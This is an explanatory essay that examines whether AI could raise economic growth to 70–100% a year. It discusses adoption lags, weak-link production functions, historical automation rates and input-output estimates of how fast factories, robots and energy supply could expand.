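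This small change to the formula reverses the result. If c is 0.035, catching up adds at most 3.5% a year, and potential output grows far beyond actual output. For growth to reach 70% in this way, c has to be at least 0.53, which means adoption fast enough to take output from 10% to 90% of a fixed potential in about eight years. For output to double every year, adoption would have to produce the same rise in a little over six years.

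Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favour the logistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match US productivity growth. Of the 27 countries they identified below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel did not treat this as a formal test, and US productivity grew slowly compared with a potential that doubles annually. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a wide gap creates fast growth by itself.

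AI might change what limits the speed of adoption. The countries that fell behind had few people who could put new methods to use, whereas AI that could do all human work could also plan the changes, write the software and train the staff. If AI could remove the obstacles to its own use, past adoption lags would be a poor guide to how quickly it would spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the speed of diffusion a crux in forecasts about AI. The review also notes that the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy today is consistent with either slow adoption or an early stage of the productivity J-curve.

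Nelson and Phelps themselves thought it unreasonable to assume that the adoption lag is the same however profitable the new technology is. A factory owner might wait for the old machinery to wear out if replacing it would save 1% of costs, but would have to act much sooner if competitors could produce ten times as much. Cunningham's 20 years may therefore be far too long.

But fast improvement can also give buyers a reason to wait. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that the price of information technology fell at least a hundred times faster than electricity's had, yet information technology spread more slowly. They suggest that firms may have put off buying because next year's computers would be so much cheaper. The same could happen with robots, since a firm that buys one today would have to compete with firms that buy better ones next year. Cloud software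 avoids much of this problem because customers can switch to a new model without replacing equipment.

Recent hardware has spread much more slowly than recent software. In the data compiled by Fink and colleagues, the average country adopted the internet six years after its invention, but electric cars took 37 years and solar power took 56. Those two technologies were expensive for decades after they were first built, and AI-run robots might not be. Even so, the six-year lag for a computer network is weak evidence of how soon farms and building sites would have robots.

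### Does potential double from the first year?

Cunningham starts with 100 million AIs that can each do the work of one person, and assumes their number doubles every year. He thinks roughly that many chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 will exist in 2030. He places all the AIs in the United States, where they would greatly enlarge the workforce at once. But the world has about 3.6 billion workers, so doubling 100 million AIs would raise the world's effective workforce by less than 3% in the first year. That workforce's annual growth would take more than six years to reach 70%.

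Output would grow more slowly than the workforce at first. If the exponent on labour is two-thirds, as Cunningham assumes, doubling labour without adding machines or buildings raises output by 59%. (His draft says a third, apparently by mistake.) He expects capital to catch up "pretty soon". How soon depends on how quickly people and robots can build it.

Potential could also rise in stages as AI learned to do more jobs. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a path in which AI goes from doing a fifth of jobs to doing all of them in three years.

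Suppose potential output follows the first model, with a constant human part and an AI part that starts at 5% and doubles annually, and actual output closes the gap to potential with a 20-year half-life. Counting from the day AI could start adding 5% a year, growth reaches 5% after four and a half years and 70% after almost ten. The rise from 5% to 70% still takes only about 5.4 years, because the adoption lag mostly postpones it.

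A slowdown in the AI sector would hold back growth more. Suppose AI again starts at 5% of output and grows by 100% a year, but its growth rate falls by a tenth each year, to 90%, then 81%, and so on. The economy's growth then peaks at about 34% in the eighth year and declines afterward. By the eighth year AI produces more than two-thirds of all output, but it is no longer growing fast enough to lift total growth to 70%.

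Such a slowdown is plausible because much of AI's growth has come from rising investment. If the five large technology companies doubled their investment six times, it would rise from 1.3% of US GDP in 2025 to 84% of that year's GDP. Christiano expects investment to become harder to increase once it is large, and computers and other capital to grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Doubling that labour wouldn't double research results, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. He also thinks AI and people will often produce more together than separately, which would make growth more gradual.

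Two other factors could speed up the rise in growth. Perhaps only a few million people work on AI, so AI systems equivalent to a few million researchers could noticeably accelerate the field long before they matched the billions of workers in the whole economy. Adding more AI systems also brings small economic returns today, and Christiano expects those returns to rise. He thinks the main question is how much AI earns before it transforms the economy. A gradual change is very likely if AI revenue first reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, but the outcome is much less clear if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions.

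*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but lists the rate of automation among the key open questions. Simple growth models usually take that rate as given, and small changes to it can determine whether growth reaches 70%.

### Uniform and uneven lags

If every industry adopts AI exactly ten years after it becomes available, growth follows the same path as growth in potential output, ten years later. A uniform delay therefore postpones the rise in growth without changing how long it takes. If some industries wait two years and others twelve, the rise can take much longer.

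Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size. One starts doubling its output every year, and another joins it each year until all ten are doubling. If people keep spending a tenth of their income on each industry's products, an industry's prices fall as its output grows, and its share of GDP stays the same.

| Industries doubling their output | Annual growth of the economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
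| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 10 | 100% |

Growth rises from 7% to 74% in seven years and to 100% in nine. If a new industry started only every second year, those times would double to 14 and 18 years. Spending might also shift towards whatever remained scarce, which would delay the rise further.

If each industry's products could instead replace all the others at unchanged prices, the first industry would soon dominate the economy, as AI does in the first model. Growth would pass 70% three years after that industry started. Computers were closer to the case with falling prices, since the stock of hardware grew quickly but earned too small a share of income to add much to growth.

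Lags between countries delay the rise in world growth less than lags between industries do, because many countries make similar goods. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If it alone doubled its output every year and output elsewhere stayed flat, world growth would rise from 25% to 73% in three years, as long as shortages abroad didn't hold the country back. Some countries could also use AI without building much of it. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives the example of firms using a language model from another country through a website. In its version of the gap-closing formula, how fast a country catches up depends on factors such as its openness to trade and whether its workers have the right skills.

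American industries adopted electricity more evenly than information technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that manufacturing industries took up electricity at much the same time, mostly between 1899 and 1919. By 1975, six of the 62 industries they studied for information technology had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software, while some others did not adopt it substantially until after 1985. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the electricity figures cover only manufacturing. With both technologies, the industries that led early tended to stay ahead.

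Adoption of AI has been uneven so far, with programmers well ahead of manual workers. It would probably stay uneven even if AI became as capable as people at everything, because a shipyard can't start using a new model in a day the way an office can. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models adoption with an S-shaped curve that may level off before firms have automated everything they could. The reasons it gives are the cost of checking AI's work, legal liability and the effort of fitting AI into existing systems. These obstacles are likely to differ a lot between, say, advertising and medicine.

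### When diffusion alone takes a decade

Without uneven lags, the rise would take a decade only if AI output happened to grow slightly faster than the economy's final growth rate, and there is no obvious reason why it would. In the first model, where human output is constant, economic growth takes ten years to go from 5% to 70% if AI output grows by about 74% a year. The same rise takes 5.5 years if AI output grows by 100% a year, and never happens if AI output grows by 70% a year or less. For economic growth to reach 100% in ten years, AI output has to grow by about 102% a year.

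Staggered adoption does not require such fine-tuning. If the last industry starts about ten years after the first, the rise takes about ten years, which is roughly the gap between the leaders and laggards in adopting information technology. But each industry would have to double its output every year once it started, and buying computers never made an industry grow that fast. Offices might manage it with software and more chips, but farms, mines and factories would also need robots and new plants, which would have to be built first.

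## How far do tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

In a common economic model, even unlimited AI could only double or quadruple output if people still had to do half of all tasks. If people had to do just 1% of them, output could rise at least a hundredfold. Growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. By one estimate, that share has shrunk by a little under 2% a year in the United States since 1950. For output to double every year, firms would have to automate roughly 30–40% of the remaining tasks each year.

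### The weak-link formula

A weak link is a task that limits total output because it is still slow or costly and other tasks can't replace it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were.

Economists often describe such links with a constant-elasticity production function:

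output = [a₁ × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Each y is the amount of one task that gets done, each a is that task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, more of one task can make up for a lack of another. If it is below 1, the scarce task holds output back. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple. If all tasks start out equally costly and a share s of them becomes x times more productive, output rises from 1 to

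1 / (s/x + 1 − s).

| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI is 10 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies similar reasoning to manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies. By the article's calculation, total output would rise by only 20% if AI doubled productivity in these sectors. With σ = 0.5, it would rise by 11%, because people would value the extra legal and banking work less than what they already had.

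The last few tasks matter most for timing. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 10. If that takes ten years and output keeps up with the ceiling, growth averages about 17% a year. Going from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. If that takes four years, growth averages about 78% a year.

Growth can speed up even if the pace of automation is constant. In the next table, AI takes over a tenth of the original tasks every year and does them at almost no cost.

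| Year | Tasks left to people at year's end | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | 30% | 33% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% |

If AI instead took over a tenth of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth would stay at 11%. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from different views on which of these patterns automation will follow.

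The formula leaves out a lot, including the cost of machines, changes in the list of tasks, and possible changes in σ. Firms can also sometimes avoid a weak link, as furniture makers did when they began selling flat-pack kits and left assembly to the customer.

The formula also keeps every worker in the same task, but when AI takes over accounting, accountants can do something else. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* lets all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks. With σ = 0.5 and 90% automation, this raises the ceiling from 10 to 100, because ten times as many people can work on each remaining task.

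| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

If everyone could move freely between jobs, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% in ten years would give 38% growth a year instead of 17%. Actual growth would probably fall between the two, since an accountant could retrain as a care assistant within months but not as a surgeon.

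Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly, so Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates for capital and labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such estimates are too high for individual tasks, because firms also respond to costly labour by automating more of them. They use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu think that values below about a third would prevent massive gains, but their formula gives a 27-fold gain at 0.3 with 90% automation. Over ten years, that would be 39% growth a year.

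### Automation since 1950

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, firms automate more tasks over time, but machines never get better at any particular task. Automation gives the owners of machines a larger share of income, but as machines accumulate, the automated tasks become cheap and that share falls again. These effects can cancel out, so growth can stay moderate even as automation approaches 100%. Jones and Tonetti note that the model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods.

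Jones and Tonetti extended the model so that machines improve over time. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, so they gain almost nothing at first, but they gain more later because machines keep improving and people hardly do. In US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same rate, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

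To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how many of these tasks machines did in each decade. The yearly rates below are derived from those estimates.

| Period | Tasks left to people at the end | Percentage points automated per year | Share of remaining tasks automated per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 45% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 28% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
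| 2000–2023 | 19% | 0.4 | 1.7% |

Automation has slowed by more than half in percentage points, but it has been nearly constant as a share of the remaining tasks, which produces steady growth. If firms automate a share r of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows by about r / (1 − σ), provided that workers can move between tasks and machines keep the automated tasks cheap. With r = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4% a year, about what the US has achieved. For 70% growth, firms would have to automate about 31% of the remaining tasks every year, and for 100% growth about 38%.

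These figures are only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of their explanation of past growth no longer holds.

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project growth. In the model, a fixed share of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the earlier example of research effort, where β was 3. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

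If automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep doing 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything, so national statistics could look the same for decades in either case.

Even in this slow version, growth approaches 19% a year in the very long run if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero. Long-run growth equals Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ measures how strongly more output leads to still more output. Jones and Tonetti get Φ = 0.95, but the result is very sensitive to this value. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and at 1 or above it would accelerate without limit.

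In the fast version, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must still do some essential tasks. If growth followed a curve through these figures, it would pass 70% in the mid-2050s, about thirty years after reaching 5%.

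The projections have changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be only 4% above its trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In slides from May, Charles Jones projected that growth would reach 13% in the fast scenario, compared with just under 10% in March. The rise is well beyond a decade in all these runs, but they can't be used to date it precisely.

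The model also gives surprisingly small gains from automating just one kind of work. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output at σ = 0.3. Infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would add 18%. That figure assumes the former office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be 48%.

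Radiology shows why automating part of a job may not replace the person doing it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thought hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Charles Jones, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster scan-reading makes the rest of their work more valuable.

Jones still expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He now has a competing interest, which arose after he finished his article on the subject. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June as a paid employee of Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of the article.

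### Will the remaining tasks take as long?

The result depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds, and Jones and Tonetti base that pace on the past. Responding to their January version, Coey (2026) argued in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about the model was particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey considers the model a good way to explain past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who thinks the last few years of AI progress broke with the past.

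Coey suggests several changes to the model. AI could make research more productive, by raising λ or lowering β in the research equation. It could also improve AI faster than other technologies, whereas the model has a single stock of ideas for all of them. Firms might build digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows. People may also do the hardest tasks together with AI, which would speed up the work that holds output back. Coey concedes that listing these changes is far easier than modeling them.

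By the end of March, Jones and Tonetti were also reporting the version based on the computer industry, which answers part of his complaint. But the computer industry automated about 4% of its remaining tasks a year, far below the 31–38% that growth of 70–100% would require.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth to speed up much more abruptly. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. The main evidence is AI's rapid improvement on cognitive benchmarks, which Bayesian Investor extends to physical work. That extension is the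 weakest step, because a robot that rewires houses also needs suitable hands, and a mistake could start a fire.

In some models, growth becomes fast long before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% growth requires about 50–70%. Jones and Tonetti use a broader measure, which counts 81% of tasks as automated already because it includes everything machines have taken over since well before 1950. If AI took over 30% of what people still do, their figure would rise only from 81% to 87%. With workers free to move and σ between 0.3 and 0.5, that increase could raise output by 66–104%, enough for three or four years of 20% growth. But AI would have to automate all those tasks within those three or four years, and at the historical rate this would take about twenty years.

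### Falling prices and measured growth

When a product becomes very cheap, people usually buy more of it, but if σ is below 1 they spend less on it in total, so it counts for less in GDP growth. The next table shows an economy with σ = 0.5 in which one half doubles its output every year and the other half never grows. Total output and the output of the fast half both start at 1.

| Year | Output of the fast half at year's end | Total output | Growth during the year | Fast half's share of spending at year's end |
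|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Here total growth falls from 33% to 3%, even though the fast half keeps doubling. By contrast, when AI output could replace human output, an AI sector that doubled every year raised total growth towards 100%.

Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computing rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. They regard this as evidence that σ is below 1. But the evidence is for computing as a whole, and an AI that could take over a nurse's or an electrician's work might relate differently to the rest of the economy.

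Measured growth in such an economy depends heavily on which prices statisticians use. If they valued everything at the first year's prices, output in the table would be 16.5 times its starting level after five years. With up-to-date prices, it would be about 1.9 times that level. The second figure better describes how much people gain, because the 32nd computer on a desk is worth much less than the first.

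GDP can miss large benefits. It counts what patients pay for a new drug but not the value of the extra years they live. American statisticians also value most government output by what it costs to provide, so if AI helped the same public school teachers teach twice as much, measured output would barely change. But if the question is whether the world can build and produce twice as much every year, better medicine and teaching wouldn't make up for a lack of houses or machines.

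### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years, and they doubt that all five will. For growth of 70–100%, some of these conditions would have to be much stricter.

With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, firms across the whole economy must automate about 5–6% of the remaining tasks each year for growth to reach 10% a year. That is roughly three times the historical rate and faster than even the computer industry has managed. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars still aren't everywhere more than twenty years after a famous robot car race in 2005. Automating this quickly is the hardest condition to meet by the mid-2030s, although AI that learned many tasks at once could speed up automation considerably.

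For growth to reach 70%, people must keep spending a lot on whatever AI automates. If automated goods doubled in quantity every year and kept a constant share of spending, a share of 14% would be enough for 10% growth, but 70% growth would require 77%. People could spend the rest on things that stay scarce, such as land, or on services they want from a person. In the interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls these services the relational sector. Patel, who interviewed him, wondered whether people serving other people could ever be a large part of the economy. But this sector would only have to reach about a quarter of spending to keep growth below 70%.

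Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. If the owners of AI spend the money from sales or invest it in more factories, demand holds up, though workers may be much worse off. Demand becomes a problem if owners save the money and firms see too few customers to justify new factories. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass automation must eventually shrink the economy because workers are also the customers, but owners' spending and investment can replace the spending that workers cut.

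*Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates how much investment would be needed for growth of 30% a year. If the hardware and electricity to replace a worker cost $15,000, saving about 20% of output would be enough, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country. If they cost $150,000, people would have to save everything they produced. The estimate uses 2023 prices and leaves out robots, so it is optimistic for physical work.

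Cyber incidents caused by AI could hold growth back if they destroyed a lot of economic value. Weak links make this worse because an attacker needs to damage only one of them. Charles Jones gives the financial system as an example. A single attack would matter less in an economy already growing very fast. If it destroyed a tenth of output, an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about eight weeks, compared with just over two years at 5% growth. Repeated attacks would do more harm, especially if they made firms afraid to let AI run anything important.

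The last condition is that AI automates research so thoroughly that technology itself grows explosively. Jones sees weak links here too, because computers can do complex calculations instantly but people still decide which hypotheses to test. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think this condition is necessary. In the calculation with $15,000 workers, technology doesn't improve, and all growth comes from producing more machines and AI. But they expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI can't speed up research.

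The five conditions are probably related. An AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, while making cyber attacks more dangerous. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold only 33% of the time, but because they are related, the actual chance could be much higher or lower.

### Regulation and slow automation

Governments can also create weak links by law. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on training large AI models, copyright rules that keep data from developers, and bans on using AI in courts or hospitals without human supervision. They think such rules are unlikely to block explosive growth, because countries would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous gains, and better software and cheaper chips would make AI ever easier to build in secret. They expect the rules to work more like nuclear arms control,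 which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. This shows how hard it is to keep a profitable technology from foreigners. It is weaker evidence about domestic rules, because a hospital can't easily hide that it has replaced its doctors.

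Their judgement also concerns whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, so it is compatible with regulation delaying the whole scenario by ten years. Regulation could also cut the rise short. With σ = 0.5, a law that reserved 5% of tasks for people would limit output to 20 times its starting level if workers stayed in their current tasks, and to 400 times if they all moved into the reserved ones. An economy that doubled every year would reach the first limit in about four years and the second in about nine.

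Slow automation could prevent explosive growth even without a ban. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 100-fold gain from automating 90% of tasks, which would average at least 30% a year only if it took less than about 18 years. Automating 99% gives a 10,000-fold gain, but spread over 80 years, that is only about 12% a year. They acknowledge that they can't rule out long delays.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls their review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. One reason for caution, according to Besiroglu's opponent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, is that a model's simplifications are more likely to matter the further economists take it from the conditions it was built for. This also applies to Jones and Tonetti's model, which describes seventy years of gradual automation and may be of little use for predicting the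 effects of an AI that learns new jobs in days.

### The reward for removing a weak link

The more output a weak link holds back, the more anyone can earn by removing it. In the two-part economy above, doubling the slow half's output in the first year would raise total output by a third. Doubling it after five years would raise total output by 94%. By then the slow half would take 97% of all spending, and anyone who found a way to automate it could compete for that money.

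Coey thinks that incentives this strong would steer research towards the tasks that hold output back. Jones and Tonetti's model includes some of this incentive, since rising wages encourage firms to automate tasks. But each new idea in their model improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Researchers in the model can't focus on the most valuable tasks, so it probably understates how quickly firms would automate the last few tasks that hold output back.

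Still, the incentive to automate has grown since 1950, as wages rose and machines got cheaper, while firms have kept automating at the same rate, just under 2% of the remaining tasks a year. Perhaps the growing reward has only made up for the growing difficulty. Jones and Tonetti point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking or using their hands. If firms automated the tasks best suited to machines first, the remaining ones are harder to automate. Spending more also can't remove a weak link that exists because customers want a human to do the task.

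AI that learned physical and mental work in general would weaken this argument, because firms would no longer have to invent a new machine for each task. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and automated tasks would then stop mattering for growth. The remaining weak links would mostly be physical limits, such as energy supply.

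## How fast could factories, power plants and robots multiply?

Once machines could do all the work, an economy using today's production methods could grow by about 80% a year, after allowing for construction time and costlier mining. But it would have to reinvest everything it produced and make far more metal and machinery than any economy does now. Shifting production in this way would take several years. If people consumed half of output, energy production would take about four years to double and a little over two more to double again, which is much slower than growth of 70% a year.

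### A two-industry economy

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

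Suppose an economy has only two industries, which make metal and machines. In one year they produce the following.

| | Used by the metal industry | Used by the machine industry | Left to invest | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | $10 | $40 | $0 | $50 |
| Machines | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Each industry needs $100 worth of machines to produce this much, so the economy's capital is worth $200. A tenth of it wears out every year. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 enlarge the stock. Capital therefore grows at a continuous rate of 80/200, or 0.40, which compounds to 49% a year. No mix of the two industries can grow faster for long. Robots do the work and count as machines, so the economy never runs short of workers.

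With more industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists each industry's output, A the goods it uses up per dollar of output, D the capital it must replace each year, and B the capital it holds. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the only growth rate g that satisfies the equation with nothing left over, and it requires one particular mix of industries.

The growth rate depends mostly on how much capital each dollar of output requires. If the two industries ran their machines for twice as many hours and the machines wore out no faster, the rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.90. If hours stayed the same but the machines lasted half as long, the rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

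### Growth rates with today's methods

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made this calculation for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using tables from 2017. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He also assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost around the clock. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and handles the mental work of about 130 workers.

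Each row below adds another cost to the ones above it. Round-the-clock operation still allows time for maintenance and for machines to cool.

| Costs included | Equipment used as now | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 (84% a year) | 0.85 (134%) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (75%) | 0.79 (120%) |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.51 (67%) | 0.70 (101%) |
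| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 (57%) | 0.59 (80%) |
| Household consumption | 0.23 (26%) | 0.32 (38%) |

Growth of 70% therefore requires factories to run much longer hours than they do today, which seems reasonable if robots staff them. Binder expects an automated economy to do somewhat better than the right-hand column, because robots could service machines faster than people do. If every plant ran every hour of the year, the rate with lags would be 0.95, or 159% a year.

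In Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing lowers the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, or from 120% to 58% a year. His summary for AI Frontiers, however, says that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. His price estimates could quite possibly be ten times too low. Most humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars today, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. The computing power needed to match a human brain is even less certain, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

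### Waiting for buildings

A factory's steel and concrete produce nothing until the factory is finished. This delay matters little at 3% growth, but in an economy that doubles every year, materials that sit idle for a year could have helped to build twice as much. In the two-industry economy, a half-year wait for new machines lowers the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.33, and a two-year wait lowers it to 0.22.

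Binder's figures for the whole economy show a similar pattern. Binder assumes round-the-clock operation and a wait of about five weeks for equipment, and leaves out the higher mining costs.

| Average wait for buildings and other structures | Continuous rate | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 112% |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 101% |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 93% |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 80% |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 62% |

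The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last. Binder's main estimate uses a six-month wait, which corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Production lines also need time after the building is finished. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) count eight months from groundbreaking in Shanghai to the first trial cars. They expect similar projects to take at least two years in most Western countries. At the slower speed, the average wait would be a year or more, and higher mining costs would probably push growth below 70%.

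### How much people consume

The rates so far leave nothing for households. Binder uses a standard formula from growth theory for how much people would choose to save:

growth = (g − ρ) / η.

ρ measures how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, and most estimates put it between 1 and 2. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 falls to about 0.33, close to the figure in Binder's table. Even if η is 1, growth is only 63% a year, and if η is 2, it is 28%.

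Binder doubts that households' preferences would determine how much gets reinvested. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. Rivals in business or war might therefore feel forced to keep reinvesting. But competition between countries has never made rich democracies invest most of their output in peacetime, and voters who saw production grow so much would probably want some of the gains.

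In the AI Frontiers article, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, or grow by 52% a year. That figure appears to leave out mining costs and construction lags. Using half of 0.59 as the continuous annual growth rate gives a doubling time of about 28 months, or growth of 34% a year.

### Changing what the economy makes

All these rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. The United States today makes a very different mix.

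| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |

The two-industry economy shows why this delays growth. If consumer industries hold another $600 of machines, which also wear out by a tenth a year, the economy still makes $100 of machines annually, but $80 of them replace worn-out ones. The remaining $20 enlarges the $800 stock by 2.5%, not far from the growth rate of a rich country today.

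Now suppose that consumer output stays constant and all the extra machines go to the metal and machine industries. After t years, annual machine output is

75 + 25 × e^(0.4t).

The first doubling takes 4.0 years, the second 2.4 and the third 2.0, compared with 1.7 at the maximum rate. Growth starts slowly because only a fifth of the new machines are available to make more machines. As that share rises, growth approaches the maximum.

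Binder models the transition for 71 groups of American industries. An imaginary planner decides where every new machine goes, aiming to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries without letting consumption fall below today's level. The planner can double machinery and metal production within months, because these industries are small enough for the rest of the economy to supply easily. Among the essential industries, energy takes longest to expand, since it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy to measure the size of the economy because every other industry depends on it.

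The table gives his results with equipment running round the clock. The growth rates are averages over each doubling.

| Limit on the share of output saved | Construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.4 years (33% a year) | 1.4 years (64%) |
| None | Half a year | 4.1 years (18%) | 1.9 years (44%) |
| 50% | None | 2.6 years (31%) | 1.9 years (44%) |
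| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years (17%) | 2.3 years (35%) |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years (13%) | 2.6 years (31%) |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years (14%) | 3.2 years (24%) |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years (11%) | over 3.3 years (under 23%) |

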